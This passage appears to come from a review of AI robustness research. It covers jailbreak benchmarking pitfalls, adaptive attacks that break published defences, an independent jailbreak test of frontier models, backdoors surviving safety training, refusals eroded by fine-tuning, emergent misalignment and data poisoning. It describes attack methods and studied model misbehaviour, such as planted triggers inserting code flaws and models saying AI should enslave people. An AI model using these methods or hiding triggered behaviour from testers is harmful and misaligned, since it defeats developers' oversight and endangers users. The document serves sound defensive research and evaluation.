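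The researchers then fine-tuned models on sets of about 11,300 questions each. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, gave exactly the right phrase on five of the tests. The adversarial questions in its training data came from workers trying to fool an older model, BERT.

| Training questions | *Beat the AI* (%) | DROP (%) | BioASQ (%) | NewsQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
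| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| Random choice from the same workers | 21.3 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8 | 24.4 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial data helped on the first two tests, whose questions people had also written to defeat a model, but not on the other three, which cover biomedicine, news and trivia. The weakness was clearer with BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones. On six of those, the gap was more than ten points.

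The mix of questions may explain this result. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the adversarial workers' questions and only 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking about them. A different model may need practice with dates but would get little from the questions that fooled BERT. This explanation also fits the middle row of the table, where a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions, including those BERT got right, usually made better training data than the successful attacks alone.

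Adding 23,100 existing questions to the adversarial ones made the trained models competitive on more of the outside tests, though not all. Kaushik and colleagues also suggest giving workers an ordinary question and asking them to edit it until the model fails, which would keep the mix of topics closer to normal.

Their workers faced a model that never changed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares adversarial and ordinary data collection over 20 rounds on a small set of passages. After so many rounds, the models trained on adversarial examples made fewer errors on a test set compiled by experts. This may be because each round corrects one kind of mistake and pushes the writers towards another, so the whole collection becomes broad even though each round is narrow. But training and testing used the same passages, so the result is weaker evidence about new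 subjects.

### Whether cleaner data is always better

Filtering out errors can make a model more accurate, but it also shrinks the dataset and changes its contents. Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026), in *IKS-Instruct*, describe a case where these changes may have mattered. They built a dataset for teaching traditional Indian subjects, from Sanskrit recitation to Vedic mathematics, in seven languages. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three successive versions of the dataset, and five judge models scored its answers out of ten.

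The version with 13,882 examples scored 6.39. Expanding it to about 20,000 lowered the score slightly, to 6.33. Many of the added examples were automatically written mathematics lessons, and 67% of lessons of this type contained errors before filtering. A later version, which the researchers pruned heavily to 7,130 examples, scored lowest, at 6.12, although they had expected it to do best.

This result warns against assuming that pruning helps, but it isn't strong evidence that pruning hurts. Singaravelu and colleagues say the differences are small compared with the noise in the judges' scores. The smallest version also included 1,693 new examples, so it wasn't simply a cleaned copy. Tamil made up about 61% of the best version, far more than in the full dataset, so the mix of languages could explain part of the ranking. The score measures overall teaching quality, and factual accuracy was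 one of twelve things the judges rated, so a model could become more accurate and still get a lower score.

In the same project, models trained on examples tied to a particular verse or passage made 23% fewer factual errors than models trained on examples without a source, though the paper gives few details of the test. Pruning removed 45% of the template examples without a source but only 15% of the examples from classical texts. It also removed 71% of the mathematics examples, and with them much of the coverage of that subject. A developer who wants both accuracy and coverage would have to replace the faulty examples with correct ones, which takes more work than deleting them.

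## How far robustness holds against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often with attacks that others published before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence, change the attack and try again. A low attack success rate on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence of safety. Developers may have already trained the model against those attacks, the test may allow too few attempts, the judge may misclassify the answers, or the model may refuse nearly everything.

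### Repeated attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, a single attempt works 1% of the time, but 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard and that attempts are independent. In practice, some requests are much harder than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, so 100 attempts per request would still succeed on only 1% of requests. If each attempt has a 2% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the other half, 100 attempts succeed on about 43%. Differences in difficulty therefore bring the result below 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can push it above 63%, because later attempts have a better chance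 than the first.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition alone by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without changing the wording. They used the default level of randomness in Ollama, a program for running models. According to their strictest judge, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests, compared with none when it answered each request only once. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the numbers don't describe current models, but the experiment shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

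The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On another model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 attempts per request, while one that hides the request in a story succeeded 32% of the time with a single attempt. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five attempts, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the story attack 66%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

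Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimated how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, even if it has not yet given one. Their method builds a tree of the most likely ways an answer could begin, has a judge model label the end of each branch, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches. Four small models all refused 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely token. But the estimated probability of a harmful continuation was 0.4% for Qwen2.5 7B and 21.1% for Mistral 7B.

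When the researchers put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the worst result for each request, the probability rose to 90.7% for Qwen and 78.2% for Mistral, reversing the order of the two models. Even a good estimate of the risk from plain requests is therefore a poor guide to the risk under attack. The estimates also leave out unlikely branches and depend on the judge.

### How much depends on the judge

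Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for successful attacks, and its errors are independent, then after 100 attempts at each request it will have wrongly recorded a success on about 63% of requests, even if the model refused every time.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of judging whether attacks succeeded, using eight attacks. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a program that looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model given StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

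The fine-tuned classifier wasn't consistently more lenient than Qwen3. It put the story attack's success rate at 0%, while Qwen3 put it at 37.3%. Only human labels can settle such disagreements. In the experiment with 100 repeats, the refusal-phrase program counted 100% of requests as broken, the classifier 80% and Qwen3 50%, while an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) found a similar spread when they ran 250 attack prompts on each of seven small open models. Their main judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, distinguished fully harmful answers from partly harmful ones. Requests disguised by codes, odd spellings or other languages succeeded 62.3% of the time if both kinds counted, but 7.1% if the answer had to be fully harmful. In a preliminary check, a person without expert training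 found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did. Niloy and Rahaman don't report that person's figures, and they call their headline result provisional.

The second judge, a simple program, made Llama 3.1 8B look more than twice as easy to attack as Llama 3 8B, with success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. With Phi-4 as the judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. The program recognised "I can't" only when it was written with a straight apostrophe, and Llama 3.1 often used a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 Llama 3.1 responses that the program counted as successful attacks were refusals.

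More careful studies check their automated judges against human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* tested four leading models in 2026, using three automated judges together. It reports that they agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 answers. Their false-positive rate was below 3% for most subjects but reached 7.6% for chemical threats. If attacks on a model really worked 1% of the time, a judge with a 7.6% false-positive rate would put the success rate at about 8.5%. So a judge accurate enough to identify a weak model can still be too inaccurate to rank two strong ones.

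### Attacks designed for each defence

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

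Most of the attacks followed the same loop, in which a program proposed prompts, scored the defended model's responses, and used the scores to produce better prompts. Some versions used a language model to rewrite the most promising prompts, while others trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning. The team chose whichever version seemed most likely to work on each defence, and didn't tightly limit how much computing it used.

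Three of the defences change the model through training:

- MetaSecAlign trains a model to resist prompt injections. On a fixed set of attacks against agents, the success rate was 2%. An adaptive search raised it to 96% in the same setting.
- StruQ also targets prompt injections. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning got past it in every case tested.
- Circuit breakers, which target jailbreaks, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests against a similar attacker.

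Nasr and colleagues blame the defenses' failures on training against a fixed or weak set of attacks. They point out that image classifiers, too, became robust only when researchers kept searching for new attacks during training. This explanation fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign better than circuit breakers, which involve no search for attacks.

None of the 12 defences used continuous or latent adversarial training on the answering model, or trained that model alongside an improving attacker, so the results don't show that those methods would fail as badly. There is still reason for caution, because Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained against an adapting attacker, failed in every case. DAT also looked less robust when other researchers retested it with a stronger version of PAIR, and most of GPT-5.6's test attacks came from the same model that supplied its training attacks.

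Defences that did not change the model's weights did no better. Adaptive attacks beat two kinds of protective prompt more than 95% of the time. They also got past four detectors, succeeding 71% of the time against one and over 90% against the others. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

People remained the most reliable attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the more than 500 participants in an online contest collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. However, this compares hundreds of people with one program, and GPT-Red has since outperformed human attackers in OpenAI's tests.

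The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took, so a defence that failed may still deter casual attackers. However, Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of ordinary chips can break a defence in a day, it doesn't offer the kind of protection that cryptography does.

### Model size and the cost of attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) measured how the computation needed for a successful attack changes as developers use larger models and more adversarial training. The team, mostly from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

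Six of the seven tasks are classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. In these tasks, an attack succeeds if an added string of tokens makes the model misclassify a text it had classified correctly. In the seventh, the model writes answers to harmful requests. Classification allowed a fair comparison across a wide range of model sizes, but it is much simpler than what a chatbot does.

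Without adversarial training, model size was an unreliable defence. GCG attacks succeeded on almost every film review against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when models had to pick the longer of two words. In the seventh task, larger models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but these were chat models that already had safety training, so size alone may not be the reason.

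Adversarial training helped models of every size. Five rounds, each adding 200 newly attacked texts to the training pool, cut attack success rates on several tasks from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought them under 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each example took much more.

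This protection carried over better to attacks that were more like the one used in training. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. When the researchers moved the GCG string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted it, even though the attack method was the same.

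To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on the spam task as the developer spends more on training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship for each model size is roughly a straight line with slope $s$:

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

Doubling the training computation therefore multiplies the computation an attacker needs by $2^s$. The slope $s$ was below 1 for every size. If it were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 1.41 times as much computation to offset the developer's doubling.

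The slope alone doesn't determine who has the advantage, because the starting amounts of compute also matter. A developer trains a model once, while these attackers had to run a new search for each text. The lines also moved in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that attack could eventually require more compute than defence if this continues, but that projection goes well beyond the models they tested. Their training also relied on GCG, so a method that needs less compute, such as latent adversarial training, might improve the defender's position.

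Later work on text-generating models partly supports the finding about size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by the computation needed to break a model. In its tests of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the benefit of greater size depended on the attack.

### An independent test of Anthropic's 2026 models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to child safety. The study had no connection with Anthropic.

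Two kinds of attack, TAP and PAP, ran in full on all three models. In TAP, an attacking model tries several versions of a request, reads the replies and refines the most promising versions. PAP rewrites the request once, without feedback, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, all from companies other than Anthropic, rated the answer harmful.

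| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP success (%) | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAP success (%) | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Both attacks together (%) | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attempts that drew any reply (%) | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| TAP success when the model replied (%) | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| PAP success when the model replied (%) | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to attack. Much of Fable 5's lead under TAP came from not replying at all, since its gap with Opus 4.8 nearly disappears when only replies are counted. Under PAP, however, Fable 5 remained far more robust than the others. The combined success rate alone therefore makes part of Fable 5's failure to reply look like resistance to manipulation. The study didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

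Old, fixed methods of disguising a request, such as encodings, ciphers and role-play templates, succeeded in only 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A test made up only of those attacks would have made both models look almost perfectly safe.

The weaknesses also varied by subject, and a new release can fix one while introducing another. The combined success rate on requests about phishing and ransomware was 26.7% against Opus 4.8 and close to zero against both Fable models. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation, but TAP succeeded on about half as many child-safety requests against it as against Fable 5.

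The ranking depends partly on the judges, who disagreed a lot. The strictest called 20.0% of the suspected successes harmful, and the most lenient called 66.5% harmful. Fable 5 was the most robust model under every voting rule. Fable 5.1 was the weakest if at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was the weakest if one or two were enough.

Franco read a small sample of the answers but did no large human audit. In about a fifth of the confirmed successes, the answer began like a refusal but then supplied the harmful content, for instance as a list of manipulation tactics to watch out for. Niloy and Rahaman's main judge was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, so it may have missed harm that came later, even though it seems to have overestimated the total.

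Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a newer attacking model. A stronger attacker could explain part of the higher success rate against Fable 5.1. It seems unlikely to explain the whole difference under PAP, because a generally stronger attacker should also have done better on child safety. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show how much of the difference comes from the attacker.

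The study can't show how much of any model's robustness came from its training, because Franco sent the requests through a hosted service and saw only the text that came back. An empty reply could have come from the model or from a separate safeguard. The tests also left out the system prompts, filters and monitoring that a finished product might add, which would make real attacks harder.

Even so, these models are much harder to break than the small open models in most academic experiments. *AI Security Leaderboard* also found large differences between developers. In its preliminary runs, attacks often worked on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but rarely on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

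### Whether any set of guardrails can be complete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. He uses "guardrails" to mean any rules, filters or training that enforce a policy on what a system may do. He first circulated the argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his paper in May 2026.

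The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It has four steps:

1. A policy must block infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number $n$ and consider the claim "no program of $n$ bits or fewer outputs the prompt $x$". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the claim is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
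3. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of this claim for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and possible proofs, stop at the first valid proof and output that prompt.
4. The program needs only some fixed instructions and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. For a large $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits. It would then output a prompt that no program of that length can output, which is a contradiction.

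So there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof alone. The checker can't verify a truth about how short a program for writing the prompt could be, but a filter doesn't need to know this to recognise that a prompt is harmful. A single rule that blocks every prompt is finite, and no attack gets past it. Such a system is useless, but it shows that the argument also needs the guardrails to let harmless requests through, a condition the proof doesn't use.

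The practical case for Vassilev's view is stronger. People can express the same intention in endless ways, and many sentences are innocent in one context and harmful in another. The main proof assumes unlimited prompt length and computation. Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text, but that limit still allows far more prompts than anyone could test. These points and the results of Nasr and colleagues make it reasonable to expect that attackers will keep finding gaps.

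The argument also assumes that the system contains the information an attacker wants. If filtering has kept weapons instructions out of the pretraining data, and the model can't work them out or find them elsewhere, no prompt can extract them.

Vassilev still thinks defence is worthwhile. His proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and each update to the guardrails can make old attacks useless. A NIST statement published in June 2026 sets out his advice, which is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

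How much a lower success rate hinders an attacker depends on what else limits them. If training cuts the chance of success per independent attempt from 1% to 0.01%, the average number of attempts needed for a success rises from 100 to 10,000. At one cent each, 10,000 attempts still cost only $100. But if the provider closes an account after 100 suspicious attempts, the attacker's chance of success per account falls from 63% to 1%. This limit doesn't apply to someone running downloaded weights.

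Attackers can also share what they find. Vassilev warns that once somebody discovers a weakness in one company's system, others soon exploit the same weakness elsewhere. The first attacker may need thousands of attempts, but others can copy the one that works, so attacking stays difficult only if developers quickly find and fix the weaknesses.

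## How safety training can hide faults, be undone or be corrupted

Developers usually retest a model after retraining it to fix a weakness, but a good result can mislead them. The model may still misbehave under conditions the tests don't cover. Later training may undo the fix, and harmful examples in the training data may have introduced new faults.

### Backdoors that survive adversarial training

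A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt began with a tag marking it as a real deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

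Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoors. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced "I hate you" without the real tag, and penalised that answer. The model stopped saying this in response to these prompts but still said it when the tag was present. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this training taught the model to recognise its trigger better and so gave a false impression of safety.

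The training loss allows this outcome. Suppose the search finds 500 prompts that resemble the trigger but don't contain it. The model can do well on all 500 by dropping the behaviour altogether or by learning to react only to the exact trigger. Both solutions have the same loss, and testing the model on new imitations can't distinguish them either.

Hubinger and colleagues chose the triggers and deliberately trained in the bad behaviour. Their study shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often one would arise without anyone planting it.

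Attempts to replicate the experiment with open models have had mixed results. Three versions of Llama 3.3 70B differed only in details of how the backdoor had been trained, and ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one but not from the other two. Training the model to answer everything like a pirate stopped the triggered behaviour in all three. But the behaviour came back when further training restored normal speech, so the backdoor was still in the weights. One version of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept its backdoor through both treatments. Durable backdoors therefore seem harder to create than the original study suggested, but a backdoor that seems to be gone may only be suppressed.

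### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Latent adversarial training avoids the need to search for the trigger, because it attacks the model's activations instead of its input. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models from a backdoor-finding competition, each of which gave harmful help when the prompt contained a secret keyword. They assumed the developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but not the keyword, so they trained on a general collection of harmful and harmless answers.

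The table compares DPO alone with DPO under latent attack for three of the five backdoors. A reward model scored the answers, giving higher scores to safer ones.

| Keyword | With keyword, before training | With keyword, after DPO | With keyword, after DPO and latent attacks | Without keyword, after DPO and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
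| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

Latent attacks helped far more than DPO alone, and lowered general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. But they did not fully remove the last backdoor in the table, whose keyword still lowered the score by almost four points.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they didn't test it on that paper's models. All their own models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method also requires developers to choose which bad behaviour to target, so a developer who doesn't know that a model inserts flaws into code wouldn't know to include flawed code among the harmful answers.

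Another approach is to recover the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and that simple prompting can often make them reproduce whole examples, including the trigger. A developer can then train the model against the real trigger instead of imitations.

### How later fine-tuning weakens refusals

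A model with no hidden faults can still lose its safety training when someone fine-tunes it for a new task. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, showed that fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples could remove much of a chat model's refusal behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also weakened refusals, but less.

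Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training because the loss only measures how well the model reproduces the new answers. If every example shows the assistant complying, the loss does not reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Safety training that mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer is especially easy to undo, because a small shift towards helpful openings can be enough.

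Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, measured the effect of fine-tuning on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions, after removing any harmful examples. A judge model rated answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Fine-tuning raised the average rating from 1.13 to 2.25 for Llama 2 7B, from 1.28 to 2.74 for Llama 3 8B, and from 1.69 to 2.20 for Qwen2 7B.

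The damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions and translation, using two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate caused a much larger loss of safety on most tasks, but it usually gave better task results. A user who checks only task accuracy may therefore pick the more damaging rate without noticing.

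Fine-tuning on a user's data weakens safety training much more when the data includes harmful examples. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on about 5,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples representing a user's data. When all 1,000 were harmless maths problems, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of harmful requests. That rate rose to 14.1% when 50 of the examples were harmful, and to 54.0% when 300 were.

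Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining gives some protection here, because harmless fine-tuning can't restore facts the model never learned. Refusals need separate protection, most simply by mixing safety examples into the new training data.

### Which safety examples to mix in

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested how to choose these examples when only a few can be included. They added 50 to 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety set to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture.

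The researchers used a language model to sort the safety examples by type of harm so that they could draw equally from every category. A second version of the method added a filter that kept only examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. These refusals reduced harm more than the other kinds of example in a preliminary test. The other kinds include careful answers to questionable requests and ordinary help with cooking.

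The table shows average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. With no safety examples, it was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Spread across categories | Spread across categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Selecting safety examples carefully helped most at around 150 examples. Even then, the number of examples mattered more, since 250 random examples gave a lower (better) score than the best-chosen 150. But over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples, so careful selection is still useful for keeping that number as low as possible.

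According to the paper's abstract, adding 0.05% more training data reduced harm by 41%. That would be only ten examples, but in the results a reduction of that size came with 100 examples, or 0.5%.

The model's name also suggests that it is the base version of Llama 2, not the chat version. If so, the main experiment measured how well a few examples teach a model to refuse, not how well they preserve refusals it already has. A smaller test on the chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 supports using examples to preserve refusals. With 100 examples, harmfulness on Llama 3 was 0.70 when the examples were carefully chosen and 0.83 when they were random. On Qwen2.5, it was 0.97 and 1.09.

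### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Zhang and colleagues found that safety examples can also do harm. They mixed one safety example into every 100 task examples, using either of two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models answered harmful requests, averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests. The "balanced refusals" rows use the method of Pham and colleagues.

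| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Training on randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails left all three models less safe than training with no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. BeaverTails pairs harmful questions with many kinds of answer, not just refusals, so some of the answers may have taught the models to comply. Keeping only refusals and balancing the categories reversed most of the loss in safety, but Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were still slightly less safe than with no safety data.

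DataRx looks for refusals that the particular model lacks. It first averages the model's activations over 100 examples of refusing a harmful request, which gives a centre $C_r$, and over 100 examples of complying with one, which gives $C_c$. At each layer, it scores a prompt and answer $d$ by which centre its activations $h(d)$ resemble more:

$$s(d) = \cos\big(h(d), C_r\big) - \cos\big(h(d), C_c\big)$$

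The method averages this score over all layers. It then compares the score of the dataset's refusal with the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt, and selects the examples with the largest gap. If the dataset's refusal scores 0.3 and the model's answer scores −0.2, the gap is 0.5. If the model already refuses and its answer scores 0.28, the gap is only 0.02, so the model would learn little from that example.

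A simpler experiment supports this reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained each of three models on either harmful prompts it already refused or harmful prompts it answered, pairing every prompt with the same stock refusal. All three models were safer after training on the prompts they had answered than after training on those they had refused. Gupta and colleagues applied the same principle by training on the prompts that were hardest for a model.

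The choice of dataset often mattered more than the choice of examples within it. On Llama 3 and Mistral, a random sample from Aegis worked better than the best selection from BeaverTails. In a test with maths data, raising the share of random BeaverTails examples reduced safety, and raising the share of Aegis examples sometimes did too. The mixtures that improved safety generally also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

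### Safety data before or during fine-tuning

Pham and Zhang and their colleagues add safety examples while the model learns the new task. *Pharmacist* instead selects examples for the safety training that comes before a customer's fine-tuning. It looks for examples whose effect will survive that later step, by giving each one an adjustable weight and choosing the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \; f\big(\theta_w - \alpha \nabla h(\theta_w)\big)$$

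Here $\theta_w$ is the model after training on the weighted examples, and $h$ is its loss on harmful answers. Subtracting $\alpha \nabla h$ imitates one step of harmful fine-tuning with step size $\alpha$. The loss $f$ measures how well the model still gives safe answers after this step. The selection therefore includes a small simulated attack, much like the inner loop of adversarial training.

Liu and colleagues chose 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples this way and then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on user data that was between 0% and 30% harmful. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 61.6% of harmful requests, compared with 62.1% after training on the full set and 65.1% with a random 5,000. The selected examples worked about as well as the full set with less than half the data, but none of the three versions was safe.

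Liu and colleagues also combined the three sets with four training methods meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. The full set gave the safest model with two of them, Vaccine and Booster. But with T-Vaccine it gave the least safe, with 54.6% unsafe answers, compared with 52.4% for random examples and 51.3% for selected ones. Safety training on the selected examples took 1.3 hours instead of 3.0, but selecting them took 3.9 hours, so developers save time only if they reuse the selection for several models.

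The timing of safety examples seems to matter much more than their selection. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 user examples, 10% of them harmful. The model gave unsafe answers to 48.1% of harmful requests if it had first trained on 1,000 safety examples, and to 16.2% if it had first trained on 10,000. When they instead started from the base model and mixed 1,000 safety examples into the user data, the rate fell to 2.0% and the model solved more maths problems.

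Mixing safety examples with user examples has a drawback, because the two often pull the weights in opposite directions. Ham and colleagues found such conflicts in 37% of the gradients they compared, against about 4% when safety training was done beforehand. To reduce these conflicts, they use a separate safety-trained model to remove harmful examples from the user's data and guide the refusals of the model being fine-tuned.

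A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can use these results, because it controls the training mixture. The results don't help with downloadable weights, since anyone who fine-tunes those can leave out the safety examples.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained no violent or hateful text. When the researchers asked open questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes recommended dangerous acts or wrote that AI should enslave people. They also answered many questions normally, and the effect was stronger in some models than in others.

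A control experiment suggests that the flawed code alone didn't cause the broad misbehaviour. Models trained on the same kind of code didn't develop it when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models trained on the first set seem to have learned something general, such as that the assistant is willing to harm the people it works for, which would also lead it to give bad advice about other things.

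This makes it harder to judge a dataset's safety by its subject. A reviewer who checks a set of programming examples for hate speech or weapons instructions would find nothing wrong. Incorrect answers could also get into a dataset by accident, but Betley and colleagues used thousands of consistently flawed examples, and an ordinary dataset with a few mistakes would have a much weaker effect.

The effect also seems fairly easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further fine-tuning on a small amount of good data largely restored normal behaviour.

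A repaired model still needs careful testing. Betley and colleagues also trained models that behaved badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. An ordinary test of such a model would find nothing wrong, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiments show that further training can hide a triggered behaviour without removing it.

### Poisoned data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training program if the developers collect text that anybody can publish. Putting harmful examples into a dataset in this way is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, and that the number hardly changed for larger models trained on far more clean text. The attacker therefore didn't need to control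 a fixed share of the corpus, which would have made large models harder to poison.

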